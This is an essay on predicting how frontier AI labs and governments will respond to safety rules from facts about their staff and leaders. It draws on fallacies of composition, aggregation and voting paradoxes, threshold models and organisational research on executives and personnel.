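# Predicting how AI labs and governments will behave from the people in them

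## What is being inferred, and from what

The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Governments and the labs themselves have begun to write safety rules, a term that covers any law, treaty, official standard or published company commitment meant to limit the dangers of AI. Anyone who drafts such a rule, or negotiates with a foreign government over one, wants to know in advance how the organisation on the other side will respond. Organisations are hard to observe directly, but their people give interviews, sign letters and testify in public, so forecasters often start from the people.

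One typical argument is that a lab will accept regulation because its researchers fear AI. Logicians call this composition, which means inferring that a whole has a property because its members have it. Here the whole is the organisation, and its members are everyone who belongs to it, including staff, advisers, executives and officials. Another typical argument is that a lab's staff do not care about safety because the lab fought a bill. This is division, which means inferring from the whole to its members. It can also lead to a forecast, since someone who believes the staff do not care will expect no resignations or internal resistance when the lab next cuts corners on safety.

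Both kinds of inference are sometimes sound. If every page of a book is in French, so is the book, but we can't infer the book's length from every page being short. Textbooks call the bad inferences "the fallacy of composition", though Finocchiaro (2015), in *The Fallacy of Composition*, lists how to distinguish incorrect arguments of this type from fallacious ones as a problem for future research.

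The forecast that a lab will accept regulation because its researchers fear AI has more steps than it seems to. The researchers fear AI, people who fear AI favour rules on it, and what the researchers favour determines what the lab does, so the lab will accept regulation. The forecast is most likely to fail at the third step, which the short version leaves out. That step concerns aggregation, the process by which the views of many members become one decision, and it depends on the decision procedure, the rule that fixes who decides, on what question and in what order. If the same researchers worked in a lab where they vote on releases and in one where the chief executive decides after talking to the lawyers, there would be no reason to expect the two labs to act alike. "Its researchers" also often means the few who speak in public, and if those few are unrepresentative, the forecast can fail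 even when the lab's decisions perfectly reflect its members' views.

Inferring from a lab's opposition to a safety bill that its staff don't care about safety also relies on two unstated assumptions. The first is that a lab fights only bills its staff oppose, but the lab may not have asked them. The 2024 letter from lab employees backing California's SB 1047, a safety bill that some of their employers opposed, suggests as much. The second is that nobody who cares about safety could oppose a safety bill, but a person can care a great deal about safety and still think a particular bill is badly drafted.

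### Four responses to a rule

"The lab will accept regulation" is too vague to be a forecast, because too many different outcomes would fulfil it. An organisation's response to a rule can mean any of four things it does about the rule. Suppose a law requires every frontier lab to test each new model, before release, for its usefulness to someone building a biological weapon, and to publish the results.

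- The position taken is what the lab says and lobbies for: it backs the law, opposes it, or asks for amendments that would change its effect.
- Compliance on paper means that the lab publishes a document with the right headings by the deadline, whatever happened in the laboratory.
- Compliance in substance means that competent people run serious tests, early enough for a bad result to delay the release.
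- Avoidance means that the lab arranges its affairs so that the law does not bite, for instance by releasing the model from another country or keeping it just under the size at which the law applies.

These behaviours can occur together or in sequence. A lab can lobby against the law in spring and obey it in full by autumn, while another can welcome it and then publish reports with little detail. A government can likewise sign a treaty, file every declaration it requires, and continue the forbidden programme at an undeclared site.

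A forecast of how a lab will respond to a law has to name the particular response, or nobody can score it afterwards. Responses can also be scored at different times, because a lab's position is public before the law passes, while the quality of its testing may stay unknown for years. Naming the response also matters because different people in the lab handle each one. Policy staff and executives settle the public position, lawyers produce much of the paperwork, and researchers run the tests. So the researchers' fear of AI might be decent evidence of how carefully a lab will test its models but nearly worthless for predicting how it will lobby.

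### Consisting of people, explaining through people, predicting from people

People who defend forecasting an organisation's behaviour from its members tend to say that a company is just people. Much less follows from this than it seems, because the remark combines three claims. The first is that organisations consist of people and the relations between them. The second is that any proper explanation of what an organisation does must run through individuals. The third is that a forecaster can use facts about individuals to predict what the organisation will do.

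The claim about what organisations consist of is the safest. Lukes (1968), in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, treated it as a truism that groups consist of people, and institutions consist of people plus rules and roles. Philosophers have since tried to make this claim precise, under the name of ontological individualism. Epstein (2014), in *What is Individualism in Social Ontology?*, gives the usual formulation, which is that any two possible worlds that match in every fact about individuals, everywhere, past and present, also match in every social fact, including which companies, laws and presidents they have.

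Nearly everyone in the debate accepts this thesis, though Epstein has argued that it is false even on a charitable reading. Even if it is true, it is very weak. It leaves open which facts about which people fix a given social fact, and Epstein is explicit that it implies nothing about explanation. It also covers facts about everyone in the world. Epstein notes that a narrower version, in which local facts about individuals would be enough, fails for social properties. For example, whether a lab is breaking the law depends partly on what legislators did last year, and whether it leads its market depends on its rivals. So even if a lab consists only of people, many of the facts that bear on its conduct can be about people who have never worked there.

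The sociologist Max Weber defended the claim about explanation in *Economy and Society* (1922), where he set out methodological individualism, the doctrine that explanations of social events must go through the actions of individuals and the reasons behind those actions. Weber accepted statements such as "the company plans" or "the company suffered losses". But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* reconstructs his argument, only individuals have motives, and we understand an action by grasping its motive. Apologising for a cough is an action in this sense, while the cough itself is mere behaviour. On this view, we cannot properly understand a company's conduct without grasping the reasons of individuals.

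Weber wanted general explanations, so he built them on a model of a typical agent acting rationally and left the actual motives of particular people to historians. Methodological individualism therefore doesn't support studying the personalities of chief executives. An economist who says that any executive facing such competition would have rushed the release is still a methodological individualist. The philosopher Daniel Little points out in *Methodological individualism* that the doctrine also doesn't commit anyone to the view that people are selfish or that social facts have no effects of their own. Social scientists valued it partly as a guard against an error closely related to the fallacy of division, which is to assume that whatever is in a group's interest is also in each member's interest. Some Marxists held that capitalists keep a pool of workers unemployed to hold wages down. The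 political theorist Jon Elster replied that each single employer gains by hiring, regardless of what would benefit employers as a class.

Lukes thought methodological individualism was either too strict or empty, depending on what counts as a fact about an individual. He ranked such facts from least to most social: brain states, then aggression, then power and esteem, then acts like voting or cashing a cheque, which make no sense without elections and banks. Barring facts of the last kind would rule out most of the explanations that historians and sociologists give, but if the doctrine admits them, it amounts to a preference for talking about the bank-teller instead of the bank. The same problem arises with a lab's head of safety who is cautious and can veto a release. Both are facts about her, but caution is a disposition, a lasting tendency of a person, while the veto is part of the lab's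 decision procedure. So a forecaster who succeeds by knowing about the veto has not shown that dispositions predict what labs do.

Prediction is a separate matter, and the clearest sign is that prominent methodological individualists gave up on it, at least for particular events. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) used the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can know all that, so the result lies beyond scientific prediction. A spectator who knows the rules can still predict the kind of thing that will happen, which Hayek called a "pattern prediction". He added that social outcomes depend on how the individual elements connect with one another as well as on what each is like, so averages and frequencies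 cannot replace the missing detail.

Elster similarly held that explanations in social science should in principle refer only to individuals and their actions, according to a review of *Explaining Social Behavior* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. But in *A plea for mechanisms* (2010), he wrote that the causal patterns used in such explanations "allow us to explain but not to predict", because we generally do not know what triggers them or what effects they will have.

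In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold: the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. One person has threshold 0, one has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins in. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, yet the riot has shrunk from 100 people to one. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first square and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. Those reports commit the fallacy of division by inferring what individuals are like from what the group did,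 and they are wrong about nearly everybody present, because the two crowds differ by only one person.

The crowd consists only of people watching one another, and their reasons fully explain each outcome. But a forecaster who had surveyed the crowd and knew only its average willingness to riot could not have predicted which outcome would occur. Someone with the full list of thresholds could calculate it. If F(x) is the share of the crowd with thresholds at or below x, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and repeating this calculation until r stops changing gives the outcome. This requires every threshold and the rule by which people react to one another, while forecasters of AI labs have only a few interviews and perhaps a survey.

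The riot example probably applies less widely than its fame suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model with people who occasionally act out of turn, and most of the unpredictability went away, because a stray rioter can bridge the gap where the process would have stalled. They still agreed with Granovetter that a group can get stuck in an outcome that does not match its members' preferences. A lab also differs from a crowd. The model suits choices that people make while watching how many others have gone first, such as whether to sign an open letter or join a walkout, and is little help with a lobbying position that four people draft in an office. The example does show that a group can consist of its members and be explained by them even when its behavior can't be predicted from what one can realistically learn about them.

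Forecasters can also predict what a group will do while knowing almost nothing about its members. List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological individualism and holism in political science*, argue that some social regularities hold across many different arrangements of individuals, and should be explained at the level of the whole system. One of their examples is the hypothesis that democracies do not go to war with each other. If it is true, it holds for democracies with very different citizens and leaders, so knowing who is in each cabinet adds little. If labs' responses to safety rules follow regularities of this kind, forecasters should study those regularities rather than the individual researchers.

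### Three views of what drives an organisation

There are three competing views of what determines an organisation's behaviour. On the people view, it is the dispositions of its members, above all those of key people. On the incentives view, it is competition, money and rivalry, whoever the members are. On the procedures view, it is routines, the division of labour and internal bargaining.

A single case seldom decides between the people, incentives and procedures views. Suppose a cautious founder with a patient investor sets up a strict review board, and the lab holds back a risky model. Supporters of the people view will credit the founder, those of the incentives view the investor, and those of the procedures view the board. Telling the views apart requires cases in which one of these factors changes while the others stay roughly the same. If the people view is right, a lab's conduct should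 shift when its leader leaves suddenly but the market and the sign-off process stay as they were. If the incentives view is right, labs with very different staff should respond alike to the same rule under the same competitive pressure. If the procedures view is right, the same people under the same pressures should reach a different decision when the voting rule or the order of business changes. Experimenters can make this last comparison in small groups by assigning the rule at random.

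Outside laboratory experiments, such clean changes are rare. People choose their employers, leaders rewrite procedures, and competition affects which leaders last, so the three causes tend to change together. Documents written before the outcome, especially minutes and internal memos, help because participants tend to remember having had better reasons for a decision than they did. The conclusion can also depend on which response the evidence concerns. Lobbying positions are the easiest to observe, but a comparison based only on them might favour the incentives view even if the dispositions of a few researchers determined how seriously the same labs ran the tests.

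## When a fact about members carries over to the organisation, and when it does not

Anyone who knows every employee's salary can work out a lab's payroll without knowing who reports to whom. But a lab's caution depends on which employees make the decisions, not just on how many are cautious. A lab can employ hundreds of cautious people and still release models recklessly if they work in recruitment and accounts while a few reckless people approve the releases.

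One way to test whether a fact about a lab's members carries over to the lab is to imagine that they all swap jobs but keep their salaries and temperaments. The payroll and the number of people with doctorates would stay the same, but the lab's caution could change, because it depends on which jobs the cautious people hold.

An organisation's honesty also depends on how it shares and checks information, even if every member is honest. Suppose a lab's evaluators truthfully report in March that a model has passed its safety tests. Engineers retrain the model in April and truthfully log the change. In May the press office, which has seen only the March report, announces that the model now on sale has passed its tests. The lab has misled the public even though nobody lied. Conversely, a lab with several habitual liars can publish accurate reports if outside auditors check every figure.

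The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst proposed a more general test, which Finocchiaro (2014) discusses in *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality*. Under this test, a property passes from parts to whole only if the property is absolute and the whole is unstructured. Being square is absolute, but being heavy is relative, since every part of a machine can be light for a part while the machine is heavy for a machine. The inference from cautious staff to a cautious lab fails both conditions, because we call people cautious by comparison with other people, and a lab is highly structured. Finocchiaro points out that these conditions are at best necessary, so a property that meets both may still fail to carry over. The test also seems too strict, because a machine is structured and yet has mass if all its parts do.

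### Why the label "fallacy of composition" settles little

Govier (2006), in *Duets, Cartoons, And Tragedies*, argued that the fallacy of composition is a genuine and important fallacy. Finocchiaro (2013), in *Debts, Oligarchies, and Holisms*, objected that it is not a fallacy in the traditional sense of a common kind of argument that seems correct but isn't. He drew largely on Govier's own analysis, which shows that people reason from individuals to groups in several different ways.

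A forecaster might generalise from three worried researchers to the whole lab, but the sample may be too small. Another might argue by analogy that a lab will respond to danger as a frightened person would, but the analogy may be poor. A third might infer that a lab takes safety seriously because that best explains why its staff talk about it so much, when a better explanation is that journalists keep asking them about it. Each argument goes wrong for a different reason, and we would criticise it in the same way if it had nothing to do with groups. On Finocchiaro's account, all three oversimplify how individuals combine into a group, and there are many ways to do that.

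He also found that writers use the label for three different patterns of reasoning. In the first, someone confuses "each" with "all together", as when they conclude that all buses use more petrol than all cars because a bus uses more than a car. In the second, they reason from the parts of a thing to the whole, as with the machine. In the third, they reason from members to their group, as when they conclude that because one farmer gains by grazing cattle on common land, all the farmers would gain if they all did.

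Economists would resist dropping the term "fallacy of composition". Finocchiaro notes that economists on both the left and the right warn against the fallacy, and he thinks it would be rash to dismiss them. Paul Samuelson's 1955 textbook defined it as holding that what is true of a part is, "on that account alone", also true of the whole. Finocchiaro observes that the quoted words exclude any further premise about how the parts relate to each other. With such a premise, the inference may be a good one.

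In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels argued that democratic societies inevitably become oligarchies. He had studied political parties, above all the German Social Democrats, and found that even parties with democratic aims ended up under the control of a few leaders. Extending this finding to whole societies required the premise that a society is organised like a party, which he left unstated. The political scientist Robert Dahl replied that a democratic society allows its parties to compete with each other, while a single party need not allow competition inside itself. The political sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset added that democracies have checks and balances that parties lack. Both replies reject Michels's premise without disputing what he found inside the parties.

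Critics sometimes attribute the fallacy of composition to arguments that may be good. One philosopher argued that the case for global warming commits it by averaging temperatures from many regions. Finocchiaro (2023), in *Do Arguments for Global Warming Commit a Fallacy of Composition?*, replied that such critics confuse this argument with a different one, a hasty generalisation that all the effects of warming are harmful.

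Calling a forecast a fallacy of composition doesn't show that it is wrong. It is more useful to write down the premise that links the members to the organisation. For example, a forecaster could get from "the researchers fear AI" to "the lab will test its models thoroughly" by adding that the fearful researchers design the tests and that nobody above them can cut the tests short. The forecaster can check that premise by reading the lab's published procedures or asking former employees, without surveying anyone's feelings about AI.

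### Three people decide whether to release a model

Even if you know every member's opinion and know that the majority rules, you may still be unable to predict the decision. Suppose three people, A, B and C, must decide whether their lab releases a model. The lab's rule is to delay only if the model is dangerous and the safeguards are inadequate. Each of them applies the rule correctly to their own beliefs.

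| | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the chair takes a vote on each question and then applies the rule, the committee finds by 2 to 1 that the model is dangerous and by 2 to 1 that the safeguards are inadequate, so the lab delays. If the chair instead asks who wants to delay, the committee votes 2 to 1 against, and the lab releases the model. The members and their beliefs are the same in both cases. The outcomes differ because A and B form the majority on danger and A and C form the majority on safeguards, so only A accepts both grounds for delay.

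Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, who may have to decide whether a valid contract existed, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) showed that it can arise for any group that decides connected questions, and named it the discursive dilemma. The group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule the majority.

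It may even overrule everybody. In another of their examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each claim, so if they vote claim by claim, they commit themselves to a sacrifice that none of them wants.

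List and Pettit then proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. Take a group of at least two people who must judge two separate claims, the conjunction of those claims, and the denial of the conjunction. No method of turning their individual judgements into group judgements can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of complete and consistent individual views.
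- It always produces complete and consistent group views.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It settles each claim using only the members' judgements on that claim, and treats all claims in the same way.

If the committee votes on danger and safeguards and then applies the rule, it gives up the last condition, because it ignores what its members think about delay. If it lets one person decide everything, it gives up equal weight. Any real organisation has to give up at least one of these conditions, and you can't tell which from its members' opinions alone.

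The questions may come up at different meetings. A lab might decide in January that a model is dangerous, decide in March that its safeguards are inadequate, and consider in May whether to release it. The lab's earlier findings and published rule would then point to delay, even though most of the committee wants to release the model.

### Whether an organisation can have views of its own

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues from such cases that some organisations are group agents, with their own beliefs and aims, which can differ from their members'. Any group with a purpose builds up a record of judgements, which eventually conflicts with what most of its members currently want. Pettit's example is a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If it votes in September to increase other spending as well, it will lose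 credibility. To avoid this, it will usually have to let its earlier judgements dictate the later one, even if most members favour the increase.

A group that does this regularly keeps its views consistent over time and acts on them. Pettit holds that this is most of what it takes to have beliefs and intentions, and sees no good reason to say that the group only appears to have them. The three workers' company judges that the sacrifice is worthwhile, although none of the workers does. This contradicts the philosopher Anthony Quinton's claim that attributing a belief to a group is only an indirect way of saying that all or most of its members hold it.

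Pettit denies that groups are conscious, and describes them as persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". He also accepts that if we copied all the members, with their judgements and their willingness to follow a certain procedure, we would copy the group's judgements too. So his argument gives no reason to doubt that a lab's decisions can be predicted from facts about its people, as long as those facts include the procedure they accept. The main lesson for a forecaster is that a lab's past commitments may predict its next decision better than a survey of its current staff.

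Individualists doubt that we need group agents to explain any of this. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, asks whether group agency is real or a fiction. One individualist reply is that the dilemma arises only if members vote sincerely, and they often have reason not to. Suppose B mainly wants the model released and knows that the chair will take separate votes on danger and safeguards. B can vote that the model is not dangerous while believing that it is. The committee then finds 2 to 1 that the model is not dangerous, and the lab releases it, as it would have done after a direct vote on delay. On this view, the members' preferences determined the outcome, and the procedure made no difference.

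Because of B's vote, the minutes also record a finding that the model is safe, though two of the three members think it is dangerous. Anyone who later treats that finding as evidence of what most members believed will be wrong.

No voting rule completely removes the incentive to misreport preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite about rules that always pick a single winner and can select at least three different outcomes. If such a rule accepts every possible set of preferences and doesn't make one person a dictator, someone can sometimes do better by misreporting what they want. Voters may not take that chance, though, because they need to know a good deal about the others' preferences and may also need to do difficult calculations.

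The individualist reply is therefore strong for small committees whose members know each other's views and care mostly about the outcome. It is weaker where one team judges the danger, another judges the safeguards, and neither knows what the other will conclude. It is also weaker where evaluators sign their findings and would be embarrassed to be caught slanting them.

If the individualists are right about a particular committee, its decisions become easier to forecast. When everyone votes to get their preferred outcome, a forecaster can predict the decision under either procedure by counting the members who want to release the model. The procedure matters so much only when members vote sincerely, as Pettit's argument requires.

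### When members watch one another

Arrangement can matter just as much when there is no formal vote. Suppose 100 lab employees are deciding whether to sign a letter against a release, and have the same thresholds as Granovetter's original crowd, from 0 to 99. If the organisers show a running count of signatures, all 100 will sign. If they hide the count until the deadline, only the person with threshold 0 will sign, because everyone else is waiting for others to go first. An executive who sees only one signature might wrongly conclude that the other 99 employees are content. A forecaster predicting dissent inside a lab should therefore consider what employees can see of each other's choices as well as how angry they are.

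### From the organisation back to its members

Inferences from wholes to members can fail even when a forecaster has excellent statistics. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 US census. An ecological correlation is a correlation between figures for whole groups. Across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.773, and across nine larger regions it was 0.946. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203.

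States with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.526), even though foreign-born individuals were somewhat more likely to be illiterate (0.118). Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was relatively literate.

The reason is that a correlation across individuals has two parts, one between groups and one within them:

r = ηX · ηY · rB + √(1 − ηX²) · √(1 − ηY²) · rW

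Here r is the correlation across all individuals, rB is the correlation between the group averages (weighted by group size), and rW is the correlation among individuals within their groups. ηX² is the share of the variation in the first characteristic that lies between groups, and ηY² is the same share for the second. Someone who has only the group averages knows rB and nothing about rW. In the immigrant case, the between-state term is negative, so the within-state term must be larger than 0.118 for the two to add up to 0.118.

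The same mistake is easy to make with AI labs. Suppose two labs have 100 employees each. At one, 20 people have signed a letter about the dangers of AI and 20 oppose a certain safety bill, while at the other both figures are 50. Every signatory at both labs could support the bill, even though comparing the labs suggests that people who sign such letters tend to oppose it. Only data on individual employees could show whether they do.

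An organisation's choices can mislead in a similar way. Suppose three executives must choose whether to comply with a safety rule in substance, comply only on paper, or avoid it. The first ranks the options in that order. The second ranks paper first, then avoidance, then substance. The third ranks avoidance first, then substance, then paper. The executives prefer substance to paper, paper to avoidance, and avoidance to substance, each by 2 to 1.

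This is Condorcet's paradox. If the executives vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the third option will win, whichever one it is. An outsider who watched the lab's responses over several years might conclude that its leaders were erratic or unprincipled, even though each of them had held a clear and stable view throughout.

*Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences* (Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober, 2021) shows that when everyone's choices fit one theory of decision-making, their pooled choices can still appear to fit a rival theory. Because the pooling causes the distortion, larger samples, better data and repeated studies can't reveal or correct it. Someone who watches a lab's decisions for ten more years may therefore learn little about its executives without records of how individuals voted or what they argued for. The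 paper shows that this can happen, but it doesn't show that most group decisions hide their members' preferences this badly.

Survey averages can also suggest a way of deciding that no individual uses. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options, such as two political candidates, that differ in several features, and researchers estimate how much each feature matters on average. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* reports that many participants appeared to use a "take-the-best" rule, which means choosing based only on the most important feature that differs between the options. If half of a lab's staff judged safety rules only by their cost and the other half only by how much danger they prevented, the average would suggest that employees weighed cost against danger, though none of them did.

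A group's stability can also mislead, because its members may be changing in ways that cancel out. In an example from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ten per cent of a population lose their faith every year and another ten per cent find it, so the level of religious belief stays the same. Similarly, a lab might hold the same position on regulation for five years while many of its employees change their minds in both directions, or leave and are replaced.

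### When composition is safe

Forecasting from members works best when they think alike, when the forecaster knows the decision procedure, and when members make up their minds independently.

Members can disagree and still be similar enough for their consistency to carry over to the organisation. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that the discursive dilemma does not arise if the members can be lined up in a single order so that, on every question, all those who say yes stand to one side of all those who say no. The majority's views are then consistent, and with an odd number of members they are the views of the person in the middle.

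The release committee fails this test. C must stand at one end of the line, because only C thinks the model harmless, and B must stand at the other, because only B trusts the safeguards. That puts A, the only person in favour of delay, between two people who oppose it. If C also trusted the safeguards, A, B and C would line up from most to least worried, and the committee would hold B's views on every question: the model is dangerous, the safeguards are adequate, and release can go ahead. Voting question by question would then give the same answer as voting on the outcome. Staff who differ only in how much they worry about AI in general may well line up like this, but specialists who know about different risks probably won't.

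Even when all the members agree on an outcome, the organisation may reach the opposite one if it votes on their reasons. The three workers all opposed the pay sacrifice, but a vote on their reasons would have committed them to it. A survey of whether researchers support a safety rule should therefore also cover their reasons.

If members disagree, the forecaster has to know the decision procedure in some detail, including what happens when no side wins. List and Pettit point out that a group can avoid contradicting itself by requiring large majorities. If it must judge k connected claims, it is enough to accept a claim only when more than (k − 1)/k of the members support it. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject any accepted claim, so even if the group accepts all k, at least one member must accept them all. Since that member's views are consistent, so are the group's.

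With three claims, the threshold is more than two-thirds, so a committee of three must be unanimous to reach it. A, B and C would therefore reach no finding on danger, safeguards or delay. The lab would then follow its default, which might be to release a model unless the committee objects or to hold it until the committee clears it. Two labs with the same staff and voting rules but different defaults could act in opposite ways.

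Independence matters most when the forecast is about whether an organisation will get something right. *The functional aspects of selective exposure for collective decision-making under social influence* summarises Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to a group choosing the better of two options by majority vote. If the members vote independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, the group is more reliable than any of its members, and becomes almost certain to be right as it grows. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time, a group of three is right 65 per cent of the time and a group of 101 about 98 per cent. So a lab can judge much better than its individual employees, and the forecaster can calculate by how much.

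This works because independent errors tend to cancel out, as *Making better decisions in groups* explains. If all 101 people rely on the same faulty test of a model, or defer to the first colleague who speaks, their errors no longer cancel out, and the group may be right only 60 per cent of the time. If each member is more likely to be wrong than right, adding independent members makes the group less accurate.

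Predicting an organisation's behaviour from its members is also simple when one person decides alone. A forecaster needs to know that person's views and can ignore disagreement among the rest of the staff, unless it changes the decider's mind. It is harder to establish whether the person with the title is the one who decides.

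## The view that the people decide: staff, advisers and leaders

Even if members' dispositions determine what an organisation does, a forecaster still has to know which members matter. Some supporters of the people view say the staff, because a lab can't easily replace them. Others say the leader, or the few people the leader consults. These answers can lead to different forecasts about the same rule, such as the imagined law on testing models for biological-weapons risk.

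### Researchers who can leave

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist who had invested in AI for more than a decade, uses supply and demand to argue that staff can influence what AI labs do. Very few people can make a model do things that no earlier model could. A technologist once told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but the doctorates that labs look for take years to complete, and standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more. Airbnb, by comparison, could choose from thousands of people for most of its jobs. An AI lab that lost its researchers might not survive, so its executives have to consider what the researchers want.

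For their power to matter, the researchers must also want different things than their executives do. The author thinks they often do, because they hear more outside criticism, have less ego at stake in changing their minds, and have less reason to put the share price first. Lab staff have opposed military contracts, asked the US securities regulator to investigate their own company, and threatened to leave en masse until a dismissed chief executive returned.

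On this version of the view, if the researchers want the biological tests done properly, the lab will comply in substance, and its lobbyists won't fight the law so hard that researchers resign. The forecast about testing is safer than the one about lobbying, because researchers run the tests themselves.

The author admits that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, and that executives control the budgets, which can reach billions of dollars for training one model. When people resign because they can't change a lab's direction, others, often with similar ideas, take their places. The author also reports that lab executives privately agree about how powerful their staff are, but readers can't check this.

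A threat to resign is more useful against something only one lab does than against something every lab does. Someone worth $5 million a year to one lab can probably get a similar offer from another, so resigning may cost them little. But if every lab is lobbying against the same law, a researcher who objects has no better lab to move to. The scarce-talent argument therefore better supports forecasts of how one lab will differ from its rivals than forecasts of what all labs will do.

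The scarcity may not last, either. In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI. Resignations will do less harm to a lab that manages this.

### Why members may be alike

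The scarce-talent argument depends on there being staff who disagree with management and have not yet left. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider gave a reason to expect few of them. In his attraction-selection-attrition model, people apply to organisations that seem to suit them, managers hire the applicants who seem to fit, and employees who turn out not to fit leave, so over the years the members become alike. Schneider concluded that people's attributes "are the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior" (quoted in Jackson and Chung, *The People Make the Place Complicated*, 2008).

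If Schneider was right, predicting a lab's behavior from the people in it is much more reliable than it looks. A forecaster who has met ten people from a lab would have a fair idea of what the rest are like, and it would matter less who held which job.

The main American test partly supports him. In 1998 *Personality and organizations*, by Schneider, Smith and colleagues, compared the personality scores of about 13,000 managers in 142 organisations. According to *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, the organisation a manager worked for accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in scores, or 16 per cent after allowing for industry. So organisations differ, but about three-quarters of the variation was among managers in the same organisation.

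Differences between organisations also don't show that the people inside each one agree. Two labs could have average caution scores of 4 and 6 out of 10 even if both employ people at every point on the scale. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* measured agreement directly among 2,745 managers from 165 European organisations. Agreement was 10 to 39 per cent within organisations, 30 to 63 per cent within industries and 56 to 68 per cent within countries, so these managers resembled their compatriots more than their colleagues.

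The separate steps of Schneider's model have mixed support too. In an early experiment, *Do People Make the Place?*, subjects received job offers from two organisations and accepted one. Those who chose differently differed in their need for achievement, but not in the other needs the researchers measured. The evidence on leaving is better, though it concerns occupations rather than organisations. Using German career data from 2005 to 2017, Rossetti (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, found that people were more likely to leave an occupation if their personality differed from that of others in it. If that holds in AI, researchers at rival labs may have more in common with each other than with the lawyers at their own lab, and we could learn little from a survey of AI researchers about what distinguishes one lab from another.

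Similar personalities don't guarantee similar opinions about a law. If a lab's staff do become alike, the scarce-talent argument gets weaker. Each researcher who resigns in protest leaves one fewer person pressing for safety from inside, and a lab that prefers to hire believers will lose its critics even faster. Its behaviour may then be easier to forecast from its staff, but only because they no longer disagree with its leaders.

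### What leaders notice

Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed upper echelons theory in 1984. They started from the fact that the head of a large organisation faces far more information than anyone can absorb. Executives' experience and values affect where they look, what they notice and how they interpret it. Executives choose a strategy based on that partial picture, so the organisation's conduct partly reflects the people at the top. They rarely agree to take personality tests, so Hambrick and Mason suggested predicting their choices from visible facts such as age, education, career and length of service.

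The leader version forecasts a lab's response from its chief executive's background and record. A chief executive who used to run a laboratory might see the biological-testing law as a technical problem that the lab can solve, while one who came up through sales might see it as a threat to launch dates. Such differences may matter more in an unfamiliar situation than in a routine one. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, argue that the way managers divide their scarce attention magnifies small differences in expertise in complex environments and reduces them in simpler ones.

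### Managers who change firms

It is hard to separate a manager's influence from the firm's, because a cautious firm may simply hire cautious managers. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, got round this by following slightly more than 500 top managers who each worked for at least two of about 600 large American firms between 1969 and 1999. Each manager had to stay at least three years in each firm. They estimated an equation of this form:

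policy = year effect + firm effect + effects of the firm's current circumstances + manager effect + error

The firm effect captures whatever is constant about a firm. A manager effect appears only if similar unexplained behaviour occurs at both firms while the same manager is there.

Adding the managers to the equation raised the share of variation it explained by an average of more than four percentage points. The gain was about 11 points for the number of acquisitions but only two for leverage, a measure of debt. The firms averaged about 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager at the 25th percentile lowered that figure by 0.49, and one at the 75th raised it by 0.44. When a manager's first firm had one per cent more leverage than expected, the second tended to have about half a per cent more. When Bertrand and Schoar pretended that managers had joined their second firm three years before they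 did, the link almost vanished, so the changes seem to have followed the managers' arrival.

Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured a causal effect, because firms don't choose managers at random. A board that has already decided to expand may hire someone known for buying companies. In that case the manager's style still predicts what the firm will do, but the board's plans explain why that manager is there.

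Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, studied chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to their firms' plans. They found that firms' policies changed no more than usual after these departures but did change more than usual after others, particularly where the firm probably had more candidates to choose from. This suggests that boards were choosing a style along with a person. They also found no sign that managers carry their styles from one employer to another. A planned change of leader at a lab may therefore be most useful to a forecaster as evidence of what the board wants.

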